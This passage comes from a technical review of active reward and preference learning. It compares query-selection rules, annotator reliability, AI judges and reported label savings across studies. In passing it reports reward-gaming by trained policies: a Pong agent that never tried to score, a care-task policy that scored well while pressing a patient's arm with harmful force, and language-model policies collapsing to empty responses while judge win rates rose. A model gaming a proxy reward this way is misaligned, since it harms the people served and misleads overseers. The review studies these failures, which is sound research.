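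The best of the cautious planners subtracted the unscaled variance. It led to more predictable rewards than planning on the average, but much lower ones while the agent was unsure. Some cautious agents stayed near their starting square. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and warns that an agent with a very high variance penalty might prefer a harmful action with a certain outcome to a useful one with an uncertain outcome. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) continues this cautious approach by training policies against a set of plausible rewards.

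Liampas also held some features at zero in early batches and let them vary later, and the agent reached the best performance after about 40 answers. This was an easy version of the problem, because the reward function already had a weight for each of those features. An engineer who has never thought of red-eyes may not have recorded which flights are overnight. The method from He and Dragan, which searches for edge-case environments, lets the designer add a feature at any stage and then recalculates the posterior from all the earlier answers, but someone still has to notice that the feature is missing.

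### When the true reward is not a candidate

Bayesian inference can only assign probability to the candidate reward functions it starts with. Suppose Alice minds red-eye flights only before a working day, but every candidate has one fixed penalty for all red-eyes. More answers may make the assistant confident in a single penalty, but that penalty will be wrong on some days.

Mindermann and colleagues produced this failure in an experiment where the true reward depended on products of features. When the agent wrongly assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features, its uncertainty became low but its regret in the test environments stayed high. When its candidate rewards included the products, it did well, even though it still asked only about weighted sums. The candidates therefore need to be as complex as the true reward, even if the questions are simpler. Low uncertainty is also a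 poor reason to stop asking questions, because it can occur even when the candidates leave out the true reward.

### Can real designers answer?

Both Liampas and Mindermann and colleagues used only simulated designers, who followed the assumed formula exactly. The inference depends heavily on β, the designer's assumed rationality. With β = 5, Alice's one answer would make the flight assistant more than 99.9% sure of the $3 penalty, even if she had misread the menu. With β = 0.1, the same answer would raise the expected penalty only to about $1.60, and the assistant would still buy the red-eye. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that estimating β from data improves reward learning, and that the most informative type of feedback depends on β.

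*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 11 reinforcement learning practitioners could choose between written reward functions. Participants saw pairs of reward functions for a simple game in which an agent has to find food and water, along with videos of 12 episodes ranked from best to worst. They picked the reward function that trained the better agent only 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward function agreed with the ranking, they were right 93% of the time.

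According to Mindermann and colleagues, one advantage of feature queries is that a designer can set a weight without looking at the resulting behavior. The results of Muslimani and colleagues suggest that this is risky. Designers should see the behavior each reward produces, preferably with help comparing the results.

People can misjudge a robot's behavior even when they watch it. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of systems that use language models to write and revise rewards, two of the researchers rated videos of the trained robots. Their ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 on simulated care tasks. One policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch, yet at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons,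 enough to cause severe pain but hard to see in a video. Errors of this kind would affect every answer in the same direction, whereas IRD treats mistakes as random.

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from real users. In each round, a language model writes six reward functions, the system trains a policy on each, and a person picks the best and worst from videos. The language model then uses these choices to write the next six. Five rounds take 49 comparisons by their count. With simulated answers, the method did better on all but the simplest tasks than older methods that used 15,000 comparisons. With five volunteers, the results were similar or slightly worse, but Yu, Tan and colleagues still judged them better than the language model's rewards without feedback on three of five tasks.

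ICPL shows that people can usefully choose among rewards by watching the behavior each one produces. But it keeps no posterior over rewards and does not choose which rewards to show in order to reduce uncertainty. Yu and colleagues also tested the policies on the same tasks used to train them, so the study does not show whether people's answers would correct a reward for new situations.

### The cost of planning

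ICPL's volunteers waited several hours between rounds while the new policies trained. AIRD must compute the behavior that each reward in its pool produces before the first query. This takes little compute on a small grid, but for a language model, a pool of 100 rewards would mean training 100 policies.

An approximation that takes less compute would be to generate a set of responses once and find the one each reward function scores highest. The designer would then compare the top-scoring responses from different reward functions, much as in double Thompson sampling. Unlike that method, AIRD can include reward functions that are probably wrong, such as one that ignores accuracy, if comparing their top-scoring responses would reveal more about what people want.

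## Collecting the labels and retraining

After an acquisition rule selects a batch of queries, people label them and developers retrain the reward models on the labels. The selection makes both steps harder. Acquisition rules tend to pick closely matched pairs, unusual outputs and pairs that annotators disagree on, so the labels may be least reliable on the queries where they matter most.

Developers need more labels when the labels are less reliable. Suppose two equally credible reward functions predict opposite labels for a query. A label that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits of information about which function is correct, while one that is right 70% of the time gives only 0.12 bits. Developers would therefore need more than four times as many of the less reliable labels to get the same information.

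### Are selected queries harder to answer?

The most direct measurement comes from a different task. Hachey, Alex and Becker, in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, had two astrophysics students mark the names of telescopes, stars and similar items in the same 1,000 random sentences. They then ranked the sentences by how much two models disagreed about them. The students agreed less on sentences where the models disagreed more, but the correlation was weak, between −0.09 and −0.15 depending on how model disagreement was measured. By one measure, those sentences also took slightly longer to mark per word. Targeting was still worthwhile because it cut the text needed to reach a given accuracy by 38.5%.

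Annotators have more room to disagree about preferences than about names. MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. Wang, He and colleagues found in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) that annotators took opposite sides on 45.64% of them, even though nobody had selected the pairs for difficulty. To repeat Hachey's analysis without new labels, researchers could rank MultiPref's pairs by ensemble disagreement and check whether annotators disagree more often on the highest-ranked pairs.

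People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same comparisons again after three days. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

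### Asking questions people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that must learn how fast its user wants it to move, from 0 to 10 meters per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would halve the possibilities, but the user could not tell the two apart. A popular rule called volume removal favors such queries. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this rule.

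Their alternative is mutual information, which gives two identical options the lowest possible score. They tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order. People found the mutual-information questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior learned from those answers. The mutual-information rule can include a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes, and the robot stops asking when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

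*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that learning a preference exactly requires some hard decisions, near the point where the person is indifferent. For example, to learn how much extra length outweighs a small error in a summary, developers have to ask about pairs in which the two nearly balance.

For such pairs, people need a way to avoid guessing. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" option to the choice formula:

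P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(second) − r(first)))

P(about equal) = 1 − P(first) − P(second)

Here δ is the smallest difference in reward that people can perceive. If δ is 1, people choose "About Equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are the same and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. In simulations, offering this option reduced the number of wrong answers.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offers annotators both a tie and a separate "Both bad / cannot judge" option. This distinction is useful for targeting because a tie is evidence that the reward gap is small, while "cannot judge" is a reason to remove the pair from the pool. Researchers often discard ties, as *ResponseRank* (2025) did with MultiPref, where ties make up about 26% of annotations. If developers discard ties on targeted queries, the ensemble will keep disagreeing about those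 pairs, and the selection rule may pick them again. However, annotators can overuse ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of ties ranged from zero to 25.7% across annotators, and those who used more ties agreed less with the consensus.

Better instructions and tools can help more than a better choice of pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. The reward model's average benchmark score started at 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose to 71.4, a gain small enough to be noise. When they also had notes on what a good response needed, it rose to 72.1. With search engines and AI assistants as well, it reached 74.2.

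### Repeated labels and the choice of annotator

If annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. However, the money spent on three labels for one pair could instead buy one label for each of three different pairs. Repeated labels are therefore most useful for test data and for finding out whether people really disagree about a pair.

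Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues divided their labels this way in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. They collected one label for each of 3,800 training comments and three or six for each of 1,200 evaluation comments. An expert who checked 120 of the evaluation comments agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers were unanimous.

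Developers can also choose which annotators to ask, and should send close comparisons to the most reliable ones. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a common model that multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by each annotator's reliability, β. Each answer then provides β² p(1 − p) of information about the size of the gap, where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response. If the gap is 0.2, an annotator with β = 3 provides about eight times as much information as one with β = 1. If the gap is 2, the less reliable annotator provides nearly five times as much, because the more reliable one almost always gives the same answer, which identifies the better response but not how much better it is.

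*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) tested this kind of choice on a conference-recommendation task. An algorithm that chose which teacher to ask earned more reward than one that asked teachers at random, and the random algorithm typically failed to identify the best option. An annotator's reliability can also depend on the subject, since a programmer may judge code well and medical advice badly. Some methods in the survey therefore choose the comparison and the annotator together.

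A single reliability number does not distinguish annotators with unusual values from careless ones. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) instead presents a method that chooses annotators to capture both majority and minority views, which works best with a large and diverse pool. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different groups of annotators disagree considerably about individual items. If developers send only the selected queries to experts, a reward model could therefore learn the experts' tastes as if they were a property of unusual responses. Developers could check for this by having experts label some random pairs too.

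### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

AI judges can do some of the labeling. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and sent some pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The table shows the combined system's accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to expose biases toward style.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
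|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty score measures how far a pair is from the training data rather than how evenly people would split on it, because a better judge can't settle a question on which people are evenly split. The judge's verdicts were used directly in policy training and did not update the reward model. The paper suggests sending the most uncertain pairs to people instead, but does not test this.

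*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two uncertainty thresholds to divide items among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. It cut labeling costs by 78.51% on common benchmarks while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. For targeted queries, developers should set the thresholds using queries selected in the same way, since thresholds that suit random pairs may be too lenient for harder ones.

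AI judges are also less reliable on close comparisons. *ReFigBench* (2026) used an AI judge to score reconstructions of scientific figures. When its scores for two reconstructions differed by less than two points, its preference matched people's only about half the time, compared with 87.0% when the scores differed by more than ten points.

The evidence on replacing human annotators with AI is mixed. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues filtered comparisons with AI judges alone, their reward model gained 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 with human annotators. Showing the judges similar human-labeled pairs improved on plain AI labeling by 0.9 points. Hakimi and colleagues found that in three of four cases, about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels costing $28 produced better hate-speech classifiers than 3,800 human labels costing $316.

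However, the classifiers trained on AI labels were more confident in their mistakes. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11–30% of errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 2–14% with human labels. If reward models behave the same way, training on AI labels in one round could cause uncertainty-based targeting to miss errors in the next.

### Avoiding near-duplicates in a batch

Most acquisition rules score each pair separately, so near-identical pairs get near-identical scores. If 50 pairs in the pool contrast accuracy with length in the same way, they may fill a batch of 50, even though the first few labels would remove most of the uncertainty about all of them.

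The Laplace formula shows how a diversity term helps. Suppose there are no labels yet and λ is 1. The pool has several copies of a pair with d = (2, 0) and one pair with d = (0, 1.5). Each copy has a variance of 4 and the other pair has 2.25, so ranking by variance fills a batch of two with copies. But once the batch includes one copy, the variance of each remaining copy falls to 0.8, while the different pair stays at 2.25 and becomes the better choice. The determinant used in D-optimal design is also higher for the mixed batch, at 16.25 compared with 9 for two copies.

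Developers can therefore build a batch one pair at a time, updating the matrix after each addition without waiting for answers. They can instead group similar pairs and take a few from each group.

Choosing diverse examples does not guarantee better results. Hakimi and colleagues tried two selection rules that spread each batch of 50 across the pool, and neither reliably beat random selection. They suggest that the pool had little variety left after they filtered it to comments about immigration. Diversity rules can also favor strange examples because they are unlike everything else.

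### Outliers that labels do not fix

Some pairs stay uncertain however many labels they get. For example, whether a summary is accurate may depend on a photo that is not part of the reward model's input. The members of an ensemble may keep disagreeing about such pairs, and the acquisition rule will then keep selecting them for labeling. Hakimi and colleagues cite studies, including Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in which active learning often failed to beat random selection, frequently because of the examples in the pool.

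Their own data has examples. Some TikTok comments are hard to interpret without the videos they respond to, which neither the annotators nor the classifiers had access to. Classifiers from nearly every training run misclassified the same few comments. One of these comments put a familiar quotation about accepting people as they are next to a politically charged word for cultural assimilation, with an emoji suggesting sarcasm. It was unclear whether the comment mocked the quotation or the word. Whether trained on human labels or on either of two sets of AI labels, the classifiers chose the reading that the annotators had rejected, with confidence between 0.88 and 0.94.

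A rule based on known errors would select that comment, even though a rule based on uncertainty would skip it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues apply such a rule by finding human-labeled pairs that the reward model gets wrong and retrieving up to eight similar pairs for each, which AI judges then label. This can correct confident mistakes that selecting by disagreement would miss, but if the model can't learn the original pair, it may not be able to learn the similar ones either.

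Deleting every difficult pair would be a mistake, because a short accurate summary paired with a long inaccurate one also looks like an outlier at first. Developers can instead collect several labels on a few pairs of the same kind, retrain, and test the model on others of that kind. If people disagree, more labels will not produce a clear preference. If people agree but the model doesn't improve, it probably lacks some information or cannot represent the relevant feature, and developers should set the pairs aside until they fix that.

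### Which weights and which data

Retraining takes the least compute when developers update only the heads. Wang and colleagues, for example, compute every embedding once, store it and train a small reward head on the stored values. If the embeddings don't capture the information the new labels depend on, developers also have to update the backbone, then recalculate the stored embeddings and any uncertainty estimates based on them.

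Retraining also requires the old labels as well as the new ones. In the summarizer example, the original pairs determine only that a + b = 2, where a is the reward for accuracy and b the reward for length. Targeted pairs that compare a short accurate summary with a long inaccurate one determine only that a − b = 2. If trained on these alone, the model could learn to reward brevity and ignore accuracy. Training on both kinds gives a = 2 and b = 0, so the model correctly rewards accuracy and ignores length.

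Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the comparisons they had curated so far. Hakimi and colleagues also restarted training from the original pretrained model after every batch, which keeps the order of the labels from affecting the result. Too high a proportion of targeted examples can make a reward model worse.

### Keeping a random slice

A reward model's accuracy on selected queries can differ from its accuracy in use. Suppose 90% of comparisons in use are familiar and 10% are unusual, but 80% of the selected queries are unusual. The table shows how retraining could affect both accuracies.

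| | Familiar pairs | Unusual pairs | Selected queries | Comparisons in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90% | 60% | 66% | 87% |
| After retraining | 84% | 75% | 77% | 83% |

Accuracy on the selected queries rises by 11 points while accuracy in use falls by 4. Accuracy on the selected queries can also stay low even as the model improves, because each round selects new queries that are hard for the current model.

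The solution is to spend part of each round's budget on labeling a random sample of the comparisons the reward model will score, and to keep that sample out of training. Developers need to draw a new sample when the policy changes. With 400 random pairs and an accuracy of 87%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Testing the old and new reward models on the same pairs usually measures the change in accuracy more precisely than testing them on different pairs.

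Reweighting the selected queries can replace a random slice only if every pair had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pairs fails this condition because most of the pool has no chance of selection.

A random slice provides little information about rare situations. If one comparison in a thousand requires choosing between accuracy and length, 400 random pairs will include no such comparison about two-thirds of the time. Developers need a separate test for each rare kind of comparison they know about.

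## How many labels targeting saves

Label efficiency is how few labels a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a policy trained on 20,000 random comparisons beats its starting model 60% of the time, and one trained on 5,000 targeted comparisons does equally well. Targeting has then cut the labels needed by a factor of four. But if a policy trained on 5,000 random comparisons wins 57% of the time, the same result is also a gain of three percentage points. When performance is leveling off, a small difference in win rate can correspond to a large difference in labels, so a reported saving is hard to interpret without the win rate from the same number of random comparisons.

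### Early results in simulated control

Christiano and colleagues (2017) used an ensemble of three reward models and drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they sent for labeling. They then removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. In these tests, a formula supplied 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Random queries did better than targeted ones on some tasks.

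Collecting all the labels at the start of training clearly hurt training, because the policy moved on to situations the early labels didn't cover, where the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies never ended. Collecting labels throughout training prevented this.

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared selection rules more systematically. They trained a simulated four-legged robot ten times with each rule, using simulated teachers that answered perfectly or had a single flaw, such as occasional mistakes. Selecting by ensemble disagreement or by the entropy of one model's predictions gave the best policies. Spreading the queries evenly across the candidates did no better than random selection and took longer.

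One of Lee and colleagues' teachers answered "equally good" whenever two clips had similar rewards. The uncertainty rules drew more of these answers than the other rules, but still produced better policies, because ties are also informative. The researchers found that the effects of design choices varied with the task. They did not test whether the learned rewards worked in new environments.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement in all its experiments because it had most reliably given the best policies. But *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed, and random selection recovered most of the achievable performance. In those experiments, the amount of behavior each query showed mattered much more than which clips it contained. Christiano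 and colleagues had also found that longer clips were more helpful per label, and that people needed a while to understand even a short one. Showing people more in each query may therefore save as many labels as choosing the queries carefully.

### A tenfold saving with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues reported one of the first large savings in labels for a language model. They trained a reward model but no policy. Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the reward model, which had ten heads on a frozen backbone, picked the best one. They measured on 2,048 new prompts how often the simulated rater preferred that response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

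The simulated rater was another reward model, built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences. Its labels were noisy, and two labels for the same pair matched only 62% of the time on average. That is about how often two randomly chosen people would agree if three-quarters of people preferred the same response.

The experiment compared four ways of choosing two responses to label. Passive selection took two ordinary samples from Gemini Nano. Boltzmann selection favored responses that a single reward model scored highly. The other two methods used the ensemble. One chose the pair with the highest variance across the ensemble, and the other, double Thompson sampling, looked for two responses that could each be the best.

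Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth of the labels to match the performance that passive selection reached with 30,000. The variance rule did very well at first but later fell far behind. Boltzmann selection, the best method without an uncertainty estimate, also trailed double Thompson sampling. Both methods favor promising responses from the same 100 candidates, so the difference between them is evidence that the uncertainty estimate itself helped.

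In one example, the simulated rater preferred response A to response B 57.5% of the time. Double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann selection both wrongly predicted at some point during training that B was better. Double Thompson sampling recovered because its range of plausible predictions still included A being better. Boltzmann selection had no such range and ended up predicting that B was better.

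Two features of the experiment make the saving look large. Every method's performance leveled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the reward model. When performance is nearly flat, a slightly better method can appear to save a great many labels. The test also scored methods on finding the best of many responses from the same model, which is what double Thompson sampling is designed to do. Ranking mediocre responses more accurately would not have improved a reward model's score.

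### From 200,000 labels to 20,000

In March 2026, an overlapping team at Google DeepMind extended this work to a policy that learns as the labels arrive. Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and used 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and math. They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of responses | Updates to reward model and policy | Pair sent for labeling |
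|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in | Two random samples |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Retrained from the start at each replacement | Two random samples |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Two of 16 samples, chosen at random |
| Information-directed | Current policy | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 samples with the highest variance |

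Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, and the information-directed algorithm sends for labeling the pair on which its 100 ensemble heads disagree most, as measured by variance. For a prompt about whether a comment on water-rich foods was positive or negative, the heads disagreed least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most on "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would use some labels on pairs like the first.

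With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed selection matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold saving combines several changes:

- The responses came from the current policy instead of the starting one.
- The reward model and policy learned continuously.
- The policy trained partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, whereas offline training used random pairs.
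- An adjustment called the affirmative nudge kept online training stable.
- The ensemble chose which pairs to label.

Only the last of these is targeting. The online algorithm is the fairest baseline for measuring its effect, because that algorithm generates the same number of responses and updates both models in much the same way, but picks its two responses at random. (The information-directed reward model also had a more complex main head, but this did not help the other algorithms.) Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty each bring enormous gains, but they give the tenfold figure only for the comparison with offline training and don't report how many labels uncertainty saves separately. The result is evidence that targeting helps, but its benefit could be well below tenfold.

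The affirmative nudge shows how much an unrelated detail can matter. The algorithm adjusts the policy using a signal for each response:

signal = P(this response beats the other) − 0.5 + ε

Suppose the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B. Without ε, A's signal is +0.2 and B's is −0.2, so the policy learns to write more like A and less like B. Online training without ε improved the policy for a while and then made it abruptly worse. An ε of 0.01 raises both signals slightly, to +0.21 and −0.19. Adding a small ε like this prevented the decline. Offline training used no ε and instead kept the best version of the policy saved during training.

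### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels chosen by their method would match a billion used offline, a thousandfold saving. They did not run either experiment. The prediction comes from fitting a curve to each algorithm's results and extending it:

win rate after n labels = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here a is the number of labels at which the policy matches its starting model, and b is how quickly it improves after that. If both algorithms had the same b, the saving would be the same factor for any number of labels. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed selection as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

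A billion labels is also 5,000 times the 200,000 at which the two methods were compared. The formula assumes that win rates keep rising toward 100%, but the curves in the 2024 experiment flattened. A plateau in either curve would make the projection meaningless.

A single simulated rater, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied every label and judged the final policies. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a policy learns to produce answers that this rater prefers. If the rater scored long answers too highly, a method that trained the policy to write longer answers sooner would count as more efficient.

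The variance rule that fell behind in 2024 succeeded in 2026. A likely reason is that the 2024 candidates all came from one fixed model, so the rule could keep selecting responses that were already known to be poor. In 2026 the policy kept improving, and so did its candidates.

### Large predicted gaps beat pure uncertainty

Melikidze and colleagues used a much more varied pool. For each of about 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset, they collected responses from 30 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of 20 heads scored the responses, a rule selected two, and the language model Qwen3-235B judged which was better.

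They then used each rule's comparisons to train two models with eight billion parameters: a policy, trained with DPO, and a new reward model. The table shows how much each improved on its starting score. The policy score averages four benchmarks, covering math, instruction following, truthfulness and general response quality. The reward-model score comes from the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
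|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four random responses, with one of the others | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen model against small one (DeltaQwen) | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
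| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

DeltaQwen needs no labels because it assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters always beats one with 0.6 billion. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of winning, along with its strongest rival. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

InfoMax, which chooses pairs only by uncertainty, gave the policy about a third of the improvement that random pairs did. Its lead over random pairs on the reward model was just within the noise. Double Thompson sampling, the winner in 2024, did worse than random selection on both measures. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules that choose pairs with large predicted differences in quality, did much better.

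The judge's scores help explain this. On a scale of 1 to 5, the two responses in a random pair averaged 4.5 and 3.6. Double Thompson sampling usually paired two excellent responses, averaging 4.9 and 4.6, so the policy had little contrast to learn from. InfoMax favored small, older models because their erratic quality made the ensemble uncertain, and its pairs averaged 3.7 and 3.2. DRTS paired good responses with bad ones, averaging 4.8 and 2.0.

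Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed those trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the older uncertainty rules. The claim that targeting needs one-sixth of the data comes from this result. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 targeted comparisons to match a full dataset collected without targeting, so the saving was only about a third.

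Even that smaller saving is uncertain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the reward model's average improvement was 0.282 with DeltaUCB and 0.277 with DRTS, almost the same as the 0.278 from a single run with random pairs. The repeat may have used settings tuned for policies, which would explain part of the drop. The original scores may also be too high, because Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each targeted rule and chose the best partly by its results on RewardBench 2. The advantage for policies held up better, with average improvements of 0.101 and 0.114.

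It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from estimating uncertainty. MaxMin and DeltaQwen produced strong policies without any ensemble. The experiment did not include a rule that picks the largest gap predicted by one reward model, which would have shown what the ensemble adds. The heads were built on an existing reward model, so they could probably rank responses well after very few new labels. The count of labels saved excludes the comparisons used to train that earlier model.

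The advantage also depends on the training algorithm. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, the policy improved by 0.166 with random pairs and by 0.181 with DRTS, a difference no larger than the usual variation between seeds. Taking the best of four random responses matched DRTS.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about predicted gaps. It selected whole prompts rather than pairs, favoring those where the predicted preferences among the responses varied most. This worked better than favoring prompts with the largest reward gap, especially when the predictions came from a weak one-billion-parameter reward model. A policy trained on human labels for the top 10% of prompts also scored 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than one trained on all of them. But there was no random 10% for comparison, so the selection rule may not be responsible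 for this gain.

### When random selection did as well

The clearest negative result for modern language models comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues' *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026). They trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, in which each new batch of comparisons comes from the current policy. The tasks were avoiding harm, being helpful and following general instructions. The researchers used several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges and ran each combination with three random seeds.

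Their targeted method has two stages and does not use an ensemble:

1. Find the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that it could plausibly write many different things.
2. From these prompts, select the pairs with the largest reward gap, using the rewards that DPO infers from the policy's own probabilities.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than targeting in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Targeting led in the other ten, sometimes by a wide margin. The table shows some of the more revealing cases. The benchmark change is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard tests of general ability.

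| Task, judge and model | Random: win rate | Random: benchmark change | Targeted: win rate | Targeted: benchmark change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 55% | −9.55 | 76% | +0.06 |
| Avoiding harm, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 79% | −12.35 | 97% | −0.39 |
| Avoiding harm, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | +0.48 | 66% | +0.71 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | +0.09 | 49% | +0.05 |
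| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | +1.11 | 44% | −9.42 |
| Instructions, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53% | −9.63 | 56% | −9.40 |

The large drops are collapses, in which a policy loses much of its general ability while it learns to score well with the judge. In one run with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's responses averaged 206 characters at first, but by the 500th training step all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate had still risen above 70%, so counting the labels needed to reach a 70% win rate would have made this run look like a success.

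Targeting kept Gemma-2B's average performance from collapsing on the harmlessness task. Oh and colleagues suggest it may help reduce variation between runs of fragile models. The evidence for this is thin. With three seeds, one collapsed run is enough to produce the average drop of 9.55 points and standard deviation of 15.90 that they observed with the Beaver judge. On the instruction task, targeting did not prevent Gemma-2B from collapsing with the Skywork judge, and Llama collapsed with the DeBERTa judge only when targeting was used.

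The rule itself may be part of the problem. It picks pairs for which the policy already has a large reward gap, and DPO learns little from these if the label confirms the prediction. The strength of the update is:

update strength = 1 − P(the labeled choice, according to the policy)

If the gap is zero, the strength is 0.5. If the gap is 3, the strength falls to about 0.05 when the label agrees with it and rises to about 0.95 when the label disagrees, so the rule is useful mainly when the policy is confidently wrong. DRTS and DeltaUCB also select pairs with large gaps, but they use predictions from a separate reward model, so the policy may not yet distinguish between the two responses.

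### What could reconcile the results

Four differences between the experiments probably account for most of the disagreement.

| Study | Candidates for each prompt | Basis for selection | Result compared with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 from one fixed model | Ten ensemble heads | About a tenth of the labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from the current policy | 100 ensemble heads | Higher win rates, label saving not stated |
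| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 from 30 models | 20 heads on an existing reward model | One-sixth of the labels for policies trained with DPO |
| Oh and colleagues | Several from the current policy | The policy's own probabilities | No consistent gain |

The choice of baseline affects the reported savings most. Asghari and colleagues compared their full method with offline training, which cannot collect labels on responses the policy learns to write later. Oh and colleagues gave their random baseline fresh responses throughout, so it already had the benefit that mattered so much in Pong. They suspect that the current policy's responses are informative enough for training on random pairs to work well.

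In theory, targeting can save many labels when useful comparisons are rare, but very few when they are common. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that choosing prompts at random can leave a policy far from the best one. Its proof constructs a problem in which one prompt in N provides information that the others do not. The chance that T random labels all miss this prompt is (1 − 1/N)^T. With a thousand labels, this chance is 37% if there are a thousand prompts and practically zero if there are ten.

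How well a rule works can depend heavily on the candidate pool. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to responses from the 15 largest models, the policy's improvement fell from 0.112 to 0.017, less than random pairs achieved with all 30 models. The improvement was 0.073 with the 15 smallest models, and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest together. The large models probably wrote responses of similar quality, so few pairs had a large quality gap. Samples from a single policy may be even more alike, which would help to explain why a rule based on large gaps produced little improvement for Oh and colleagues.

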